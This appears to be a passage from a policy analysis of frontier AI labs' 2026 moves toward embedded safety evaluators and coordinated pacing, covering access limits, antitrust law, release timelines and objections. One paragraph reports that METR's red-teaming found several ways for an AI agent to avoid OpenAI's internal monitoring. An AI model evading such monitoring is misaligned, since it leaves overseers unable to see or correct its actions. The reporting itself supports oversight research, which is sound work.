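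Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers complained that the arrangement fell well short of that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

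Apollo is also limited in what it can publish. It can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might leave Apollo without a definite answer.

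OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program and thinks the evaluators are well chosen, but he thinks it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the program as a way to meet the White House Accord, which is less demanding.

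Even limited access can change what a lab does. In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, based on three weeks of testing before the new program began. The testers found several ways for an AI agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

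METR has also run trial risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But those three companies and SpaceX do not seem to have announced embedded evaluators.

### What competitors may lawfully agree

Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination on pacing are "legally challenging" and need government support. The main obstacle in the US is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, regardless of their justification. A pact between labs to stop developing and releasing models looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

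Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines the options using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other labs pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk in Felstead's view |
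|---|---|
| Each lab, separately and under public pressure | Little, because the labs have made no agreement |
| An auditor with which each lab has its own contract | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's products |
| The labs, through a formal agreement | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
| Congress, by law | Largely gone, because the labs would be obeying the law |

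METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies already have the beginnings of a shared auditor. Neither has to pause in response to METR's findings. Requiring them to do so would make the arrangement much more useful for slowing frontier AI, but also much harder to defend in court.

Almost everything that would make a pause credible creates the same conflict. Firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties would all help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed, so antitrust law leaves labs freest to use the methods closest to cheap talk.

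Labs couldn't count on safety as an antitrust defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a lab's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

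An agreement to use the same safety tests, without limiting what each lab may build, would probably be much safer legally. In February 2026, the federal government opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center argued in a comment that collaboration can help competition, and that an arrangement should be judged by whether it hurts consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Shared safety research is easy to justify by that standard, unlike an agreement to slow AI development.

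Altman said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is consistent with Amodei's view, because any lab can slow itself down or admit evaluators without asking its competitors, but a joint limit on speed needs help from the government. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help by issuing guidance on when they would accept a safety agreement. Felstead considers a law from Congress the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

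### Whether any lab has slowed down

The labs kept releasing new models after September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the same day it signed the Paris Call. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. On November 18, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2, Astra and Neon first, second and third.

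These dates don't show that the labs ignored their own appeals. The labs may well have started developing the new models before September, and a lab can release models more often without improving them faster. Amodei's plan also allows releases, as long as safety work keeps up with them.

Direct measurements of progress are better evidence, but they mostly cover the period before Amodei's essay. METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, but it was comparing the year up to October 2026 with earlier years, and only the last seven weeks of its investigation came after the essay. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task public models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. That shows no sign of a slowdown by November 20, though it is weak evidence about what the labs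 have been doing internally since September.

Anthropic seems to be the only frontier lab that has announced a slowdown. It decided to start training its next models in January at the earliest, though nobody can yet confirm that it will wait that long. OpenAI put off going public in 2026, which Altman attributed to the amount of safety work it had to do. The delay may reduce pressure from investors, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to developing models more slowly.

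A modest slowdown would be hard to verify even from inside a lab. If Anthropic cut its pace by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 times the old rate, both numbers would be within the range METR considered plausible. The result also depends on how METR measures progress. Its main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, but other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

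Computing power would be easier to count, but Kaplan's December paper indicates that it would be a poor substitute. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so a limit at that level would not have affected them. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on a lab's total computing power might therefore slow the lab down even if a cap on each training run would not.

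### Objections to pacing

Critics suspect the leading labs want rules that protect them from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece published before the September essay, compares the labs to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. It objects in particular to restrictions on open models. On the night of September 12, the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

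Anthropic can answer that it admitted evaluators before any law required it to, and that its proposals on pacing apply to frontier companies. Its training delay, which came after the November elections, is also a partial response to Sacks. But whether a speed limit protects the leaders depends on its design. A cap on capability lets smaller companies catch up while the leaders wait, whereas a limit on how much each lab can improve per year preserves the leaders' advantage.

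That choice also affects how well labs can answer the objection that commercial pressure will defeat any agreement. Investors have put enormous sums into these companies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it argued for slowing down. Amodei replies that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is most plausible for a limit on yearly improvement, which protects incumbents. A limit on the level of capability is fairer to smaller companies but requires the leader to give up its lead, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests it will be reluctant to do. Labs would therefore have trouble finding one rule that reassures both their smaller rivals and their own investors.

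Chinese developers are outside all of these agreements, and Amodei accepts that this limits how far American labs can slow down. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead. If they halve their speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed, the lead disappears after 16 months. In that time the American labs make eight months of progress, so they gain eight extra months for safety work. Stopping completely would also gain them eight months before the Chinese labs caught up. Under these assumptions, the extra time equals the lead, whether they slow down or stop. They would gain more time if Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, because Chinese labs would then slow down as well.

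Amodei therefore wants agreements with China, starting with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder to achieve, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Amodei argues that each country would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure another country's AI progress. Slowing the frontier also does nothing to control the open-weight models that anyone can already download and modify, although it gives people more time to prepare for the next ones.

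Sacks's dare also raises the simpler question of why a lab that believes in slowing down doesn't just do it. The July signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Anthropic added in its June essay that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. These are good arguments against one lab stopping for a long time, but weaker ones against smaller steps, such as another month of testing, which set a lab back less and give rivals something to match. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all just publicly endorsed pacing, so a lab that took such a step in September had more reason than before to hope others would follow.

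### Which helpful conditions were present

Some of the conditions that helped people coordinate in experiments were present in 2026. There are only a few labs, and they expect to keep dealing with each other. On September 12, four of their leaders publicly supported pacing within hours of each other, so each knew that the others had heard. In Cooper and colleagues' stag hunt, promises from both sides worked much better than a promise from one.

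The promises in those experiments named an exact action, but most of the September endorsements did not. The exception was the promise to admit embedded evaluators, which is also the one the labs have acted on most. Because Altman had described the access in advance, reporters and researchers could compare OpenAI's program with his description and point out what was missing. Nobody can check a promise to "pace the frontier" this way until labs attach a number or a date to it.

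Anthropic's unconditional first step also seems to have helped, since OpenAI promised the same day to follow. The two companies could become a core group like Weber's pairs, with METR keeping a record of both. But new members would need to see that record, and Anthropic's redactions hide much of the relevant part. Membership has also changed from one text to the next. Meta and Google signed the Accord but not the Paris Call, and Meta's chief executive was not among the four leaders who endorsed pacing in September. A lab therefore can't assume that rivals who joined it in one promise will join it in the next.

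The largest gaps are in enforcement and visibility. Labs face no penalty for racing, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to create one. The students who coordinated well in Deck and Nikiforakis's experiment could see everyone's effort within seconds, whereas METR spent eleven weeks at one company and still could not determine whether the company's pace was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Labs also have no agreed threshold, like the known ones in the climate experiments, for judging when a rival has gone too far.

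Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Secure funding and access would make inspections more reliable, but the labs or a government would still have to choose the speed limit inspectors enforce.
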